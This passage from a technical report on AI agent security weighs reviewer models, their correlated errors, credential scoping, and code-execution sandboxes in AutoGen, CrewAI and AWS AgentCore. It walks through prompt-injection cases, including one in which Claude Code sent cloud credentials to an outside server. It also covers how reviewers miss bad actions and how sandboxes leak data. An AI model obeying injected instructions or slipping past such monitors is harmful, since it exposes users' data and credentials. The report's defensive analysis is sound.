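| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Clearly dangerous commands, also shown to human testers | 1,053 | 11% |
| Apollo Research's synthetic attacks, after Anthropic's fixes | Not given | 7% |
| Ambiguous operations requests, from besthub.dev | 142 | 81% |

The last row is a secondhand report, and another Claude model labelled the actions with some human checking, so the exact figure is uncertain. The direction of the result still makes sense, because the test consisted largely of cases where permission was doubtful, which Anthropic had identified as the reviewer's weak point. Some actions also bypassed the reviewer, since auto mode allows edits inside the project folder without a model check. Among the actions that reached the reviewer, the miss rate was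 70%.

Anthropic also commissioned a prompt injection test from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against them without a reviewer, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. The results for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, are more informative about reviewers. Attacks on Codex succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% with its automatic reviewer, so the reviewer reduced successful attacks by roughly 70%. OpenAI updated that reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results.

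Anthropic itself concludes that protection in the model layer "can't stand alone", and describes auto mode as one layer inside a sandbox rather than a substitute for one. An internal exercise in February 2026 shows why. A researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt that looked like routine setup but also told Claude Code to send cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. The model-based defences compare an action with what the user wants, and here the user had given the instruction. By August, Anthropic had added a category of actions that the reviewer should refuse even when a user asks for them, including leaks of secrets. This helps with this case, but it still depends on a model recognising the leak.

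### Adding a second reviewer

Suppose a reviewer misses a share *m* of bad actions. At *m* = 0.17, 170 of every 1,000 bad actions pass. A developer then adds a second reviewer with the same miss rate and lets either one block an action. A bad action now passes only if both miss it, and the share that passes is

*m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*)

Here *r* is the correlation between the two reviewers' misses. It is 0 if a miss by one reviewer gives no information about whether the other also missed, and 1 if they always miss the same actions.

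| Correlation *r* | Second reviewer's miss rate on actions the first missed | Bad actions that pass, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 29 |
| 0.21 | 34% | 59 |
| 0.5 | 59% | 99 |
| 0.56 | 63% | 108 |
| 1 | 100% | 170 |

The top row assumes no correlation, so the combined rate is 17% times 17%, or about 2.9%, nearly a sixfold improvement over one reviewer. At a correlation of 0.5, the second reviewer catches only about two fifths of what the first let through.

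The rows for 0.21 and 0.56 use measured correlations. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how often language models erred together when choosing the better of two answers. Choosing between answers is a different task from approving actions, so the values are only a guide. The average correlation was 0.21 across ten judges built from five small open models. It was 0.56 among three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as expected by chance.

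Hossain and colleagues convert the correlation into an effective number of independent judges, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). Ten judges at 0.21 are worth about 3.5. The formula also has a ceiling of 1/*r*, so at 0.56 no number of judges would be worth more than 1.8. (It describes how much independent information the group provides, and doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote.)

Using a second reviewer from another company helps less than one might hope, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found this tendency across more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company matched more often, but so did more accurate models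 from different companies. Changing the type of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the errors of language models overlapped with those of models built specifically for making decisions.

A weaker reviewer can sometimes catch more bad actions than a stronger one if it is less similar to the model it reviews. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the three leading models were wrong about 8% of the time and the small open models about 34%, but errors in the two groups had a correlation of only 0.07. If those figures carried over to bad actions, two leading models would let 48 in 1,000 through, while one leading and one small model would let 36 through. However, a small model that is wrong a third of the time would also block much more harmless work.

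### Sharing a model and a conversation

The common starter design uses one model as both agent and reviewer, often in one conversation, which makes their errors more correlated. Both roles share the same training, so they tend to have the same blind spots. They also read the same text, including any injected instruction. Wording that an attacker finds to mislead the agent will probably mislead the reviewer too, so a correlation measured on ordinary mistakes may understate the correlation under attack.

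A model can judge its own work less accurately in the conversation that produced it than in a fresh one. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate code and tool actions, sometimes in a fresh conversation and sometimes straight after producing them. In one test of whether code was correct, a randomly chosen working patch would outscore a failing one about 99% of the time in a fresh conversation, but only 89% of the time when the model rated its patch in the same response that produced it. In one setting, the bias made a reviewer five times as likely to approve a patch that followed an injected instruction.

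The bias depended on the action appearing earlier in the conversation as the model's own output. Telling the model that it had written the code made little difference, and neither did giving it more room to reason. Developers can easily miss this bias, because tests that use code written by another model often don't show it. The datasets were simple, and Khullar and colleagues didn't test long agent sessions. Still, they suggest an easy fix, which is to put the action in a new conversation before asking for a verdict.

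A fresh conversation removes this bias, but the reviewing model still shares training with the model it reviews. A developer also can't find the remaining errors by looking for disagreements. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that an internally consistent shared error leaves no contradiction to detect.

### Evidence the agent did not write

Anthropic designed auto mode's reviewer to see the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Instructions injected into a web page can therefore mislead the agent without reaching the reviewer, and the agent can't argue for its action. When Anthropic added the missing text back, the reviewer did worse on overeager actions. However, without that text, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found a job number in a query result or made it up.

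Delegation weakens this arrangement because the supervisor's instruction replaces the user's message inside a subagent, as it did in LangChain's basic example. Any task the supervisor assigns then looks authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the task when the supervisor delegates it, while the user's request is still visible. It also reviews the subagent's actions before the result goes back to the supervisor, but this second check only attaches a warning.

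Facts from outside the conversation can also help. After Apollo Research's first round of attacks, Anthropic strengthened the reviewer mainly by giving it information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public or contains unsaved work. On attacks that Anthropic had not seen, the strengthened reviewer caught about half of those the earlier version missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version caught.

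People can also provide a separate judgement, but the paid testers in Anthropic's August study added little to auto mode's. Both reviewed the same 1,053 dangerous commands. Auto mode let 116 through, and the testers caught only six of those.

A deterministic check is ordinary code whose result doesn't depend on the surrounding text. The limit on price changes in the shop example is one. Nothing written on a competitor's web page can make it allow a larger change, and a developer can test it at the exact boundary. A deterministic check also has to run before the action and refuse the action when it can't reach a result. Auto mode does something similar when its reviewer keeps blocking actions. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, it hands the decision to a person, or ends the run if no one is available.

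Code also misses some bad actions, because it stops only what its author thought to specify. Adding it to a reviewing model helps only to the extent that it blocks bad actions the model misses. If half of the 170 bad actions that pass the model are uploads to unknown addresses, a rule that refuses all such uploads leaves 85, but if the model already catches all such uploads, the rule still leaves 170.

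## Setting what tools and credentials allow

A rule that blocks uploads works only in the tools that enforce it, and nobody can write a rule for every bad action. A tool's credentials set a broader limit. A credential is a password, key or token that lets a program use a service under a particular account. The service checks that account's permissions and does not receive the agent's prompt.

### A reporting agent that can delete

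Suppose a shop builds an agent to answer managers' questions about sales. In the prompt, the developer instructs it only to read the database. Its one tool, `run_query`, runs any query the model writes and returns the result. To get the agent working, the developer reuses the shop website's database account, which can read, change and delete everything in the database.

A manager asks an agent for a summary of last week's orders and customer comments. One comment contains an injected instruction to clear out old orders. If the model follows it, the tool sends a delete command, and the database deletes the orders because the account has permission. A misunderstanding could do the same damage. If a manager asks the agent to "get rid of the duplicates," meaning in the report, the model might remove them from the table.

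What an agent can do through a tool is the overlap of two sets:

authority = (actions the tool's code will send) ∩ (actions the account permits)

Because `run_query` will send anything, the account is the only real limit here. The developer could narrow either set:

| Setup | Can the agent delete orders? | Can it read customers' addresses? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt says to read only | Yes | Yes |
| Tool accepts only queries that begin with SELECT | Possibly, since a SELECT in some databases can run functions that change data | Yes |
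| Read-only account | No | Yes |
| Read-only account limited to the sales tables | No | No, if the addresses are in other tables |
| Tool that takes a date and returns that week's sales, with the website's account | Only if the tool's code has a fault | Only if the tool's code has a fault |

A narrow tool restricts an agent's use of a powerful database account only as long as the agent can't get the password another way. If the developer later adds a shell tool, and a shell command can print the program's settings, including the password, the agent can connect to the database directly, and only the account's permissions limit what it can do there.

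An agent with a read-only account can still cause harm. If it can read the customer table and send email, it can email the table to a stranger, so the developer has to consider what its tools allow in combination.

### Where LangChain puts the limits

LangChain's security policy gives almost the same example. If database credentials allow deletion, the company says, it is safest to assume that any model able to use them may delete data. The policy recommends using read-only credentials, limiting access to the tables the agent needs, and running the agent in a container as a second layer of protection. It gives all this advice to developers, who should limit permissions "as appropriate for your application".

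The policy's advice applies even when an agent's users are all trusted colleagues. In the shop example, the harmful instruction came from a customer's comment, not from the manager. Developers might miss this because the policy's three sample scenarios all begin with a user asking the agent to do something harmful.

In the README for Deep Agents, the introductory page of its code repository, LangChain says that the package follows a "trust the LLM" model and that "the agent can do anything its tools allow". It tells developers to enforce limits in the tools or the sandbox rather than expect the model to limit its own actions. The statement is accurate and useful, but the label is unfortunate because someone skimming the page could take "trust the LLM" as reassurance about the model, when it means that the framework won't restrain the model.

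The security statement also comes late on the page. In a copy from June 2026, it is the last item, after the acknowledgements. The quick-start code is near the top, followed by a list of common questions. One is whether developers can use the package in production, which LangChain answers with "Yes!" and a link to a guide. In the December 2026 version of the package's reference page, the statement is again well below the example and the answer about production.

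Like the research assistant in LangChain's quickstart, the example gives the agent very little access. In the June version, the developer passes in a placeholder called `my_custom_tool`, and the December version adds no tool. Nearly all of a finished agent's access will therefore come from the tools the developer adds, and the example doesn't show which account those tools should use. The warning's position matters little to someone who runs the code unchanged, but it matters when they connect a database a week later and have probably stopped reading the README.

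### What LangChain counts as a flaw

Software companies often publish rules about which security reports they will consider, and these show where a company thinks its own responsibility ends. The current rules for LangChain's open-source projects are on Intigriti, a platform that handles such reports. There LangChain says it is most interested in code vulnerabilities that affect "a project's default behavior and the configurations developers commonly use". The exclusions are long:

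| Problem | Does LangChain accept the report? |
|---|---|
| A fault in framework code that affects the default setup | Yes |
| Prompt injection that exploits a fault in framework code | Yes |
| Prompt injection that makes an agent misuse a tool working as designed | No |
| A fault in a tool the developer wrote | No |
| A weakness that appears only after a developer relaxes a secure default | No |
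| A weakness in a template, example or starter project outside the framework's code | No |

The shop's deleted orders would fall outside these rules, both because the developer chose the account and because the framework ran the tool as designed. That seems fair, since LangChain couldn't have fixed the problem with a patch.

The rules are less clear about a setup that is common but not the default. In the earlier example, a developer pointed the Deep Agents file component at a real folder so that the agent could save its reports. Many developers probably do this, which would make it a common configuration, but the rules also exclude flaws that occur only in non-default configurations, so a reviewer could decide either way. Some repositories also have a file listing the risks that LangChain has already accepted, which a researcher would need to check before reporting a permissive default.

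Excluding templates and examples has a larger effect, because these are the files developers are most likely to copy. Under the rules, an example that grants far too much access won't lead to an advisory, so a developer who checks the advisories before copying it won't find a warning about it.

LangChain has a practical reason for the exclusion. Every agent that reads untrusted text is exposed to prompt injection, so without the exclusion anyone could file a report against any such agent. By early December 2026, the programme had accepted 25 of 190 submissions, or 13%. That low rate is weak evidence of how LangChain treats weak defaults, because the page doesn't break down the rejected reports, and many may have been unchecked AI-generated reports, which the rules forbid.

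LangChain's company-wide *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2026, bases the severity of open-source flaws on realistic impact in common deployments. It generally excludes "best-practice gaps" without a demonstrated exploit, and an account with too many permissions is such a gap until someone misuses it.

### The role AWS created automatically

Deep Agents leaves the choice of account to the developer, while the starter toolkit for AgentCore, AWS's platform for running agents, provides a default. A program on AWS gets its permissions from a role, which supplies temporary credentials. If the developer doesn't name a role when setting up an agent, the toolkit creates one. AWS advertises this in the toolkit's documentation as "Instant Setup" and describes the role as having "All required runtime permissions".

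Three security companies found that the role grants far more permissions than this agent needs. BeyondTrust (2026) came across the role while studying AgentCore's code interpreter, the service that runs Python for an agent. Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, examined the permissions the toolkit generates. Zenity looked at what someone could do with the role's credentials after taking over a single public agent. *AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes Zenity's findings in detail.

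| Researchers | What the default role allowed |
|---|---|
| BeyondTrust | Reading every S3 storage bucket in the account, and full access to its DynamoDB databases and stored secrets |
| Unit 42 | Reading or altering any agent's memory, starting any agent, running code in any interpreter, downloading any container image |
| Zenity | Starting internal agents, reading users' private conversations, altering agents' memory, fetching keys for connected services |

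The lists overlap only partly, perhaps because the researchers looked at different versions or different policies. Unit 42 found permissions across the whole AWS account, while Zenity reached all the AgentCore agents in the same account and region. Either way, a developer who set up a harmless public chatbot this way also gave it access to the company's other agents.

Access to the interpreters gave the role more power than its own permissions alone would. Each interpreter runs under a separate role, so an agent with few permissions could run code in an interpreter that had more. The triage agent in Google's repository similarly gained power by starting a stronger agent. Access to memory could do longer-lasting harm, because an instruction planted in another agent's memory can still influence later conversations after the stolen credentials expire, which they do after some hours.

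BeyondTrust also found that other open-source examples for the code interpreter used the same role. AWS made such reuse easy because a role for AgentCore names the service allowed to use it, and the interpreter, the agent's main program and the gateway to outside tools all share one service name. AWS would therefore accept a gateway's role for an interpreter, even if that role could read stored secrets, which a gateway may need but an interpreter doesn't.

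AWS didn't accept that the role was a vulnerability. Its security team told Unit 42 that the automatically created roles give a flat set of permissions, don't follow least privilege and "should never be used in a production system". AWS then stated in its documentation that the roles are for development and testing. When Zenity published in October 2026, an AWS spokesperson called the behaviour "expected and documented".

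The role did eventually change:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 November 2025 | Unit 42 reports the role to AWS |
| 12 January 2026 | Zenity reports it too |
| 28 January 2026 | AWS gives Unit 42 its explanation |
| 22 June 2026 | Zenity checks again and finds the permissions unchanged |
| 29 September 2026 | Zenity finds that the role can no longer start other agents, read private conversations or fetch stored secrets |

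AWS therefore left the role broad for at least seven months after the first of these reports. The note in the documentation helped people who read it, but it didn't change the permissions of agents already running with the role. It was also hard to reconcile with the phrase "all required runtime permissions". Until AWS added the note, the default was misleading, because the description suggested that the role granted only the permissions an agent needed, when the toolkit granted far broader ones.

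The security vendor Mitigant's blog post *AgentCore or AgentSore* says that the current advice is to switch from the starter toolkit to a newer command-line tool. AWS also previewed separate identities for individual agents in early December 2026, according to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight*. These identities could make it easier to give each agent its own permissions, though someone will still have to choose those permissions.

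### When something else fails

A broad role does damage only by making other faults worse, as with two kinds of fault that BeyondTrust found in AgentCore.

The first was in the interpreter's "Sandbox" network mode. AWS had described this mode as having no external access, but code inside it could still look up internet addresses, and the lookups could carry data out. BeyondTrust reported this to AWS in September 2025. AWS released a fix in November, withdrew it, and decided in December to change the documentation instead. It told BeyondTrust that its services were operating as expected, although it had given the problem a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. AWS closed the route in April 2026, a month after BeyondTrust disclosed the problem publicly. Until then, an attacker could use it to send out any data the role could read. The starter toolkit's role could read every storage bucket in the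 account, while a role limited to one bucket of public price lists would have exposed only those lists.

BeyondTrust later found that a helper for installing Python packages in AgentCore's software development kit could run commands hidden in a package name. AWS's *CVE-2026-12530* (2026) attributes the flaw to an incomplete list of forbidden characters. It affected versions 1.1.3 to 1.6.0, and AWS fixed it in 1.6.1. *A Package Name Was All It Took* (Smith, 2026) recounts how BeyondTrust's researcher then got past the new check. AWS's *CVE-2026-16796* (2026) says this second flaw affects every version before 1.18.1 and tells anyone who can't upgrade not to pass model-generated input to the helper.

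*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) lists three conditions for an attacker to obtain AWS credentials this way. Untrusted input had to reach the helper, the version had to be vulnerable, and the developer had to have set up a custom interpreter with a role attached. An interpreter without a role had no AWS credentials to expose, so BeyondTrust recommends attaching no role when the code doesn't need AWS. This is probably the easiest protection here, and it works even against undiscovered flaws.

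AWS gave the package flaws CVE numbers, severity scores and fixed versions. It disputed that the default role was a flaw, even though the role could expose far more. A developer who read only AgentCore's advisories would have learned about the package names but not the role.

### One edit permission in Google's chatbot service

The developer could have replaced the AWS role, but in the Google case, even a customer who set permissions carefully could lack the separation those permissions seemed to provide.

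Dialogflow CX is Google's service for building customer-support chatbots. Developers can add Python to a chatbot in Code Blocks, which anyone with the `dialogflow.playbooks.update` permission can edit. A company can grant that permission for a single agent, so that the person who maintains the store-hours bot can't edit the billing bot.

Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (2026) found that permission to edit one Google agent could give an attacker power over every agent in the same project that used Code Blocks. Google ran all of a project's Code Blocks in one shared environment, and code from one agent could alter the program that ran them all. The attacker could then read the other agents' live conversations and send messages in their name, including requests for passwords. Customers couldn't inspect the environment because Google managed it, and their logs didn't record the change to that program.

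Few outsiders could have exploited this flaw, because an attacker already needed edit rights (The Hacker News, 2026). In practice, the attacker would be a malicious insider or someone who had taken over a developer's account. Agents without Code Blocks were not affected. The flaw was serious mainly for organisations that relied on single-agent permissions to keep contractors or separate teams apart.

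Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025. Google released a first fix in April 2026 and a complete one in June, but Varonis doesn't say what Google changed, so it is unclear whether each agent now has its own environment. eWeek's *Google Dialogflow CX Flaw Shows AI Chatbots Need Stronger Access Controls* reports that Google said it knew of no compromised customers and that customers didn't need to do anything. But Varonis says that both it and Google recommend that customers check their chatbots for suspicious edits. That is the safer advice, because an attacker could have restored the original code afterwards.

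eWeek found no CVE number or separate Google advisory for the flaw, so the public account of how far it reached comes from Varonis. Google's service had had a related problem before. NVD's *CVE-2025-12952 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes how developers with permission to edit one kind of outside connection could gain access to the whole project. In both cases, a permission that looked limited to one agent worked through something that belonged to the project.

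### Who can choose the right permissions

Maintainers of general-purpose libraries have a good argument for leaving permissions to developers, because they can't know what each developer is building. The same database tool might serve a reporting agent that should only read data and a clean-up agent that needs to delete it. Strict defaults can also backfire, because a newcomer whose first example stops with a permission error may attach an administrator's account to get past it.

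This argument works well for Deep Agents, which supplies no account, but badly for the AWS toolkit. According to Unit 42, the toolkit can create the agent, its memory store, its image repository and its role in one process. It therefore had enough information to limit the role at least to that agent's own memory and images. AWS's later cuts also show that a narrower default was possible. The cuts may have caused trouble for some developers, such as those whose supervisor agent used the role to start its workers, but those developers could grant that one permission for specific agents.

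The argument doesn't apply to Google's shared environment. Customers had already specified which agent each person could edit, and only Google could enforce that setting.

Critics counter that people copy examples unchanged, so an example's permissions become those of real systems. BeyondTrust found the same role in other projects' examples, which supports the claim about copying, but none of the three research teams counted how many companies ran the role in production. AWS's warning suggests that AWS saw a risk of companies doing so, but it doesn't show how many did.

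Maintainers can write a safer example without knowing the right permissions for every agent. With a few more lines, the sample code for the shop's reporting agent could create a read-only database account before connecting the tool. Someone who copied it unchanged would have an agent that can't delete orders. A developer building a clean-up agent from the same code would get a database error at the first deletion, and would then have to decide which tables the agent may delete from.

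## Deciding where generated code runs

The read-only account stops the shop's reporting agent from deleting orders. If managers want charts, the developer might let the agent write and run Python scripts. A script can bypass the database tool. It can also open files, contact other computers and use any password it finds, unless the environment it runs in prevents this.

### What each place contains

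The chart script needs only last week's figures and somewhere to save the chart. But an instruction injected in a customer's comment could lead the model to add code that looks for passwords and sends them to an attacker. The table shows what such a script could do in each of the places where generated code usually runs.

| Where the script runs | Hang the agent? | Read the agent program's passwords? | Read other files? | Send data out? |
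|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent's own program | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| In a separate process on the same machine | Not with a time limit | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| In a restricted interpreter | Possibly | Only through a gap in the restrictions | Only through a gap | Only through a gap |
| In a container | Not with a time limit | Only if the developer passes them in | Only in shared folders | Yes, unless someone blocks the network |
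| In a micro-VM or remote sandbox | Not with a time limit | Only if the developer passes them in | Only files the developer shares or uploads | Depends on the network settings |

Running generated code in a separate process is less safe than it sounds, because it mainly protects the agent from crashes and endless loops. Nearly half of Hu's 70 projects do this, as does one of AutoGen's executors, the components that run generated code. According to Microsoft's *Source code for autogen_ext.code_executors.local*, this executor saves the script to a file and runs it in a new process for up to 60 seconds by default. The new process gets a copy of all the agent program's environment variables, where developers often keep passwords and API keys.

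The documentation for this executor also says that AutoGen compares command-line code with a list of dangerous commands, but the class contains no such comparison. Praxen's *AutoGen Code Execution Subsystem Analysis Report* (2026), an automated review, found none in the shared code either. Microsoft adapted the file from an older version of AutoGen, so the sentence may be a leftover. It is still misleading, although the same documentation includes a prominent warning about running generated code locally.

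A restricted interpreter runs Python with some modules and functions removed. It is a convenient fallback because it needs no extra software. But Python offers many ways to do the same thing, and the interpreter's author has to find and block all of them. A list of forbidden modules is default-open, because any module missing from it still works.

A container gives the script its own files and processes but shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel can let the code escape. A container's default privileges and shared folders may also isolate it incompletely, according to a security article from Docker, which makes the best-known container software. The article is quoted by E2B, which sells remote sandboxes.

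AutoGen's container executor adds few limits of its own. In Microsoft's *Source code for autogen_ext.code_executors.docker._docker_code_executor*, the container can write to one shared folder, which is temporary unless the developer names another. The code doesn't limit network access or memory. The chart script wouldn't find the agent's passwords in the container, but it could send last week's sales to a stranger. Developers who copy the documentation's example of sharing extra folders lose much of the container's protection, because the example gives the container write access to a user's entire home directory, where people often keep access keys.

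A virtual machine doesn't share the host's kernel, and a micro-VM is one small enough to start for a single script. A remote sandbox runs the script on a provider's computers, so the developer's files aren't there unless someone uploads them. Anthropic offers a remote sandbox in which its Claude models can run shell commands and edit files.

In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, a review for the security company Sophos, McKerchar recommends remote sandboxes over local ones because they separate files and processes more strongly and need less configuration. But McKerchar warns that a sandbox doesn't stop an agent from misusing the tools and credentials it needs for its job. An agent that holds a password and can reach the internet can leak the password from inside a sandbox. BeyondTrust found a way to get data out of AWS's code interpreter even though it was a remote sandbox. The shop should give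 the chart script one week's figures and no passwords, wherever the script runs.

### How AutoGen's default changed

Early versions of AutoGen ran generated code on the host unless the developer chose otherwise, and code execution was on by default in the agents that usually ran it. In version 0.2.8, released in January 2024, Microsoft made Docker the default, explaining that new users in particular could easily overlook the risk. With this new default, AutoGen raised an error if Docker wasn't running.

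Developers could opt out for one agent by setting `use_docker` to false, or for all agents with an environment variable. The variable is riskier because someone who sets it permanently to try an example may forget about it, and later projects on that machine will also run code on the host.

The new default also had an exception. If AutoGen was already running in a container, it ran the generated code in that same container, alongside any passwords the developer had given the agent program. For this case, Microsoft's *Command Line Code Executor*, a guide to the 0.2 versions, recommends giving AutoGen's container access to Docker's control socket so that it can start a second container for the code. This keeps the code away from the passwords, but it also lets the agent program start any container on the host, which makes a flaw in that program more serious.

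A year later, the old default returned in a new product, Magentic-One, a ready-made team in which an orchestrator directs a web browsing agent, a file reader, a coder and a terminal that runs the coder's programs. AutoGen's version at first ran those programs on the host. The commit message in AutoGen's *magentic-one-cli* (2025), dated 7 February 2025, suggests that the setting came from the project's benchmarking code, which already ran inside Docker. If so, copying the setting without the Docker container made it unsafe.

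The commit moved Magentic-One's command-line program to Docker. It left the `MagenticOne` class, which developers use in their own programs, on the host so that existing programs would keep working. It also marked that behaviour as deprecated. In the later version shown in Microsoft's *Source code for autogen_ext.teams.magentic_one*, the class uses Docker if available and otherwise runs code on the host with a warning. Code runs without approval unless the developer supplies an approval function.

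A comment in the first example says the class uses the Docker executor "by default", which is true only on a machine where Docker is running. A careful reader would find the fallback stated correctly in the argument's description on the same page.

Even with Docker running, the container isolates only the terminal. The file reader and the browser run in the main program, so a hijacked team could read local files without executing any code. Microsoft recommends running all Magentic-One tasks in containers, which would isolate these agents too, but the developer has to set that up.

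Microsoft put the same rule into a helper function, `create_default_code_executor`, that other AutoGen programs can use. Microsoft's *Source code for autogen_ext.code_executors* shows that the helper checks for Docker once, when the program creates the executor. If Docker doesn't respond, the helper issues a warning and returns the executor that runs code on the host.

AutoGen is unlikely to change these defaults now that it is in maintenance mode. Atlan, a data company, dates the start of that mode to 2 October 2025, two days after the last feature release, 0.7.5. Microsoft promised at the time that AutoGen would still get bug fixes and security patches, VentureBeat reported. The project's front page, Microsoft's *AutoGen*, now says it "is community managed going forward", which makes it less clear who will fix a security flaw. According to Atlan, the maintenance notice appears on GitHub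 but not on the documentation site, so a developer who starts from the documentation could miss it.

In February 2026 Microsoft told AutoGen users to move to its successor, Microsoft Agent Framework, which Microsoft actively maintains. The Magentic-One class has been superseded along with the rest of AutoGen, but its design continues in the new framework, where Microsoft declared it stable in July 2026.

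Microsoft provides CodeAct, Agent Framework's feature for writing and running code, in separate packages instead of the core. One of these, *agent-framework-hyperlight*, uses Hyperlight to start a fresh micro-VM for each call. Microsoft released it as an alpha version in April 2026. According to its README, the code tool fails if no sandbox is available for the developer's platform, so the package fails closed, as AutoGen 0.2.8 did.

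### Four flaws in CrewAI

CrewAI also had a tool that ran generated code in Docker and fell back to a weaker method. On 30 March 2026 CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, published note VU#221883, *CrewAI contains multiple vulnerabilities including SSRF, RCE and local file read*. It describes four flaws reported by Yarden Porat of the security company Cyata.

| Flaw | Kind of fault | Cause, according to CERT/CC | CrewAI's fix |
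|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-2275 | Code could escape the restricted interpreter used when Docker was unavailable | The code tool | Removed the tool |
| CVE-2026-2287 | The tool fell back to that interpreter if Docker stopped running | Default configuration | Removed the tool |
| CVE-2026-2286 | Search tools could fetch content from internal addresses | Default configuration | Added address checks |
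| CVE-2026-2285 | A tool for loading JSON files could read other files on the server | Default configuration | Added path checks |

An attacker who could influence an agent that had the code tool, for example through prompt injection, could combine the flaws to run code, read files and steal credentials. CrewAI didn't turn on code execution by default. The developer had to add the tool or set `allow_code_execution` to true.

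CERT/CC attributes three of the flaws to "improper default configuration settings", but that label doesn't fit two of them well. It says the search and JSON tools failed to check addresses and file paths, which is a fault in their code. But the flaw that CERT/CC attributes to the code tool depended heavily on a default, because the fallback sent code to the weak interpreter. Two of the four flaws therefore concern a default, and both concern the same fallback.

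CrewAI replied that its tool checked for Docker before every execution and that its documentation described the fallback. It also accepted that users may expect Docker isolation throughout, and that a "silent fallback" could leave them with weaker isolation than they expected. The main problem was that when the check failed, the tool ran the code with weaker isolation instead of refusing to run it.

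The documentation supports CrewAI's defence only in part. CrewAI's *CodeInterpreterTool* describes the fallback and says the tool prints which method it chose. But it calls the restricted interpreter "very limited, with strict restrictions", although the list of blocked modules had a serious gap. It also says that running code in the Docker container ensures safety "regardless of its content", then later warns that the code can reach the current working directory and any sensitive files there. A developer who read the page would have known about the fallback but could easily have overestimated the protection offered by both the interpreter and the container.

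CrewAI initially considered adding an option to fail closed. Instead, it removed the tool altogether in version 1.14.0, which CrewAI lists along with the new address and path checks. That version came out shortly before 1.14.1, which CrewAI's *Changelog* (2026) dates to 9 April 2026. Version 1.14.3, on 25 April, added tools for two remote sandbox services, E2B and Daytona. On 20 May, CrewAI told CERT/CC that its current releases had fixed all four flaws. (Developers can still turn off the path checks with an environment variable.)

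Some of the available information is out of date. The main text of CERT/CC's note still says that no complete patch exists, and CrewAI's later statement appears further down. SecurityWeek's *CrewAI Vulnerabilities Expose Devices to Hacking*, written at the time of disclosure, also reports no full fix. CrewAI did not remove the old tool from one set of documentation examples until version 1.15.19. CERT/CC's note gives no range of affected versions, so it is safest to assume that any release before 1.14.0 is affected.

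### What happens when Docker is missing

AutoGen and CrewAI both chose Docker as the main protection, but they differ in what they do without it.

| Setup | Docker running | Docker absent at start | Docker lost during a run | Message to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen 0.2.8, default | Container | Error | Probably an error at the next script, since each script gets a new container | Error |
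| AutoGen's current Docker executor, chosen explicitly | Container | Error | Error | Error |
| AutoGen's helper, and the later Magentic-One class | Container | Runs code on the host | Error, until the program creates a new executor | Warning that recommends Docker |
| CrewAI's code tool, before 1.14.0 | Container | Restricted interpreter | Restricted interpreter from the next script | A line of output naming the method |

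AutoGen's helper and CrewAI's old tool both fail open. AutoGen's fallback is weaker because code on the host is restricted only by the user account's permissions. CrewAI's fallback was harder to notice because it could begin halfway through a job that had started in a container.

With AutoGen's helper, a restart can have the same effect. Suppose the shop's server reboots after an update, and the agent program starts again but Docker doesn't. The helper can't find Docker, so it prints its warning and runs the scripts on the host. A developer at a laptop would probably see that warning, but on a server it may go into a log that nobody reads.

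The argument for failing open is that refusing to run also has a cost. A newcomer without Docker can't try the example, and a manager may not get Monday's report. Whether the refusal is worth it depends on four quantities:

- *c*, the cost of a missed run
- *q*, the chance that the fallback would complete the job
- *p*, the extra chance that a script does serious harm because it runs without the container
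- *L*, the loss if it does

Refusing is cheaper when

*p* × *L* > *q* × *c*

Suppose a missed report costs the shop $50 of someone's time, while a stolen database password would cost $100,000. If the fallback always works, refusing to run the script is cheaper once the fallback adds more than a 1 in 2,000 chance of harm per run. But a fallback doesn't always work. CrewAI's restricted interpreter, for instance, didn't let scripts install libraries, which a chart script may well need. If only half the scripts would run, the threshold falls to 1 in 4,000.

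For an agent that reads only the company's own figures, the real chance may be lower than that, and carrying on without a container is reasonable. The risk is higher for an agent that reads customer comments, because anyone can write a malicious comment and try again if it fails. An attacker may also be able to cause the Docker failure, which would make the runs without a container the most likely to contain harmful code.

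A stronger objection to failing closed is that some developers who keep getting errors will surely turn the protection off for good. But a developer who writes `use_docker=False` knows about the choice and leaves a line that a reviewer can find. With an automatic fallback, the code looks the same whether or not the container is there. The error message can also include instructions for starting Docker, and an unattended job can wait and try again later.

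A fallback with a warning is acceptable when someone is trying out an example on a machine with nothing sensitive on it. A framework can't detect whether it is running on that machine or on a server that stores passwords, so the default should suit the server. In AutoGen, a developer can get the behaviour suited to a server by passing the Docker executor to the `MagenticOne` class. Microsoft already asks developers to choose an executor in its deprecation warning, and gives the Docker executor as the example.

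### Optional sandboxes and restricted ones

In spring 2026, McKerchar found that most agent products included a sandbox, but it was often off by default. Claude Code could use the operating system to restrict access to files and the network, but only after the user turned this on. OpenClaw could optionally run each session's tool calls in a separate container. McKerchar praised OpenClaw's documentation for stating that the container is not a perfect security boundary.

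Other products apply restrictions from the start.

| Product | Without extra settings | What the user or developer can change |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, spring 2026 | Sandbox off | Turn it on with the `/sandbox` command |
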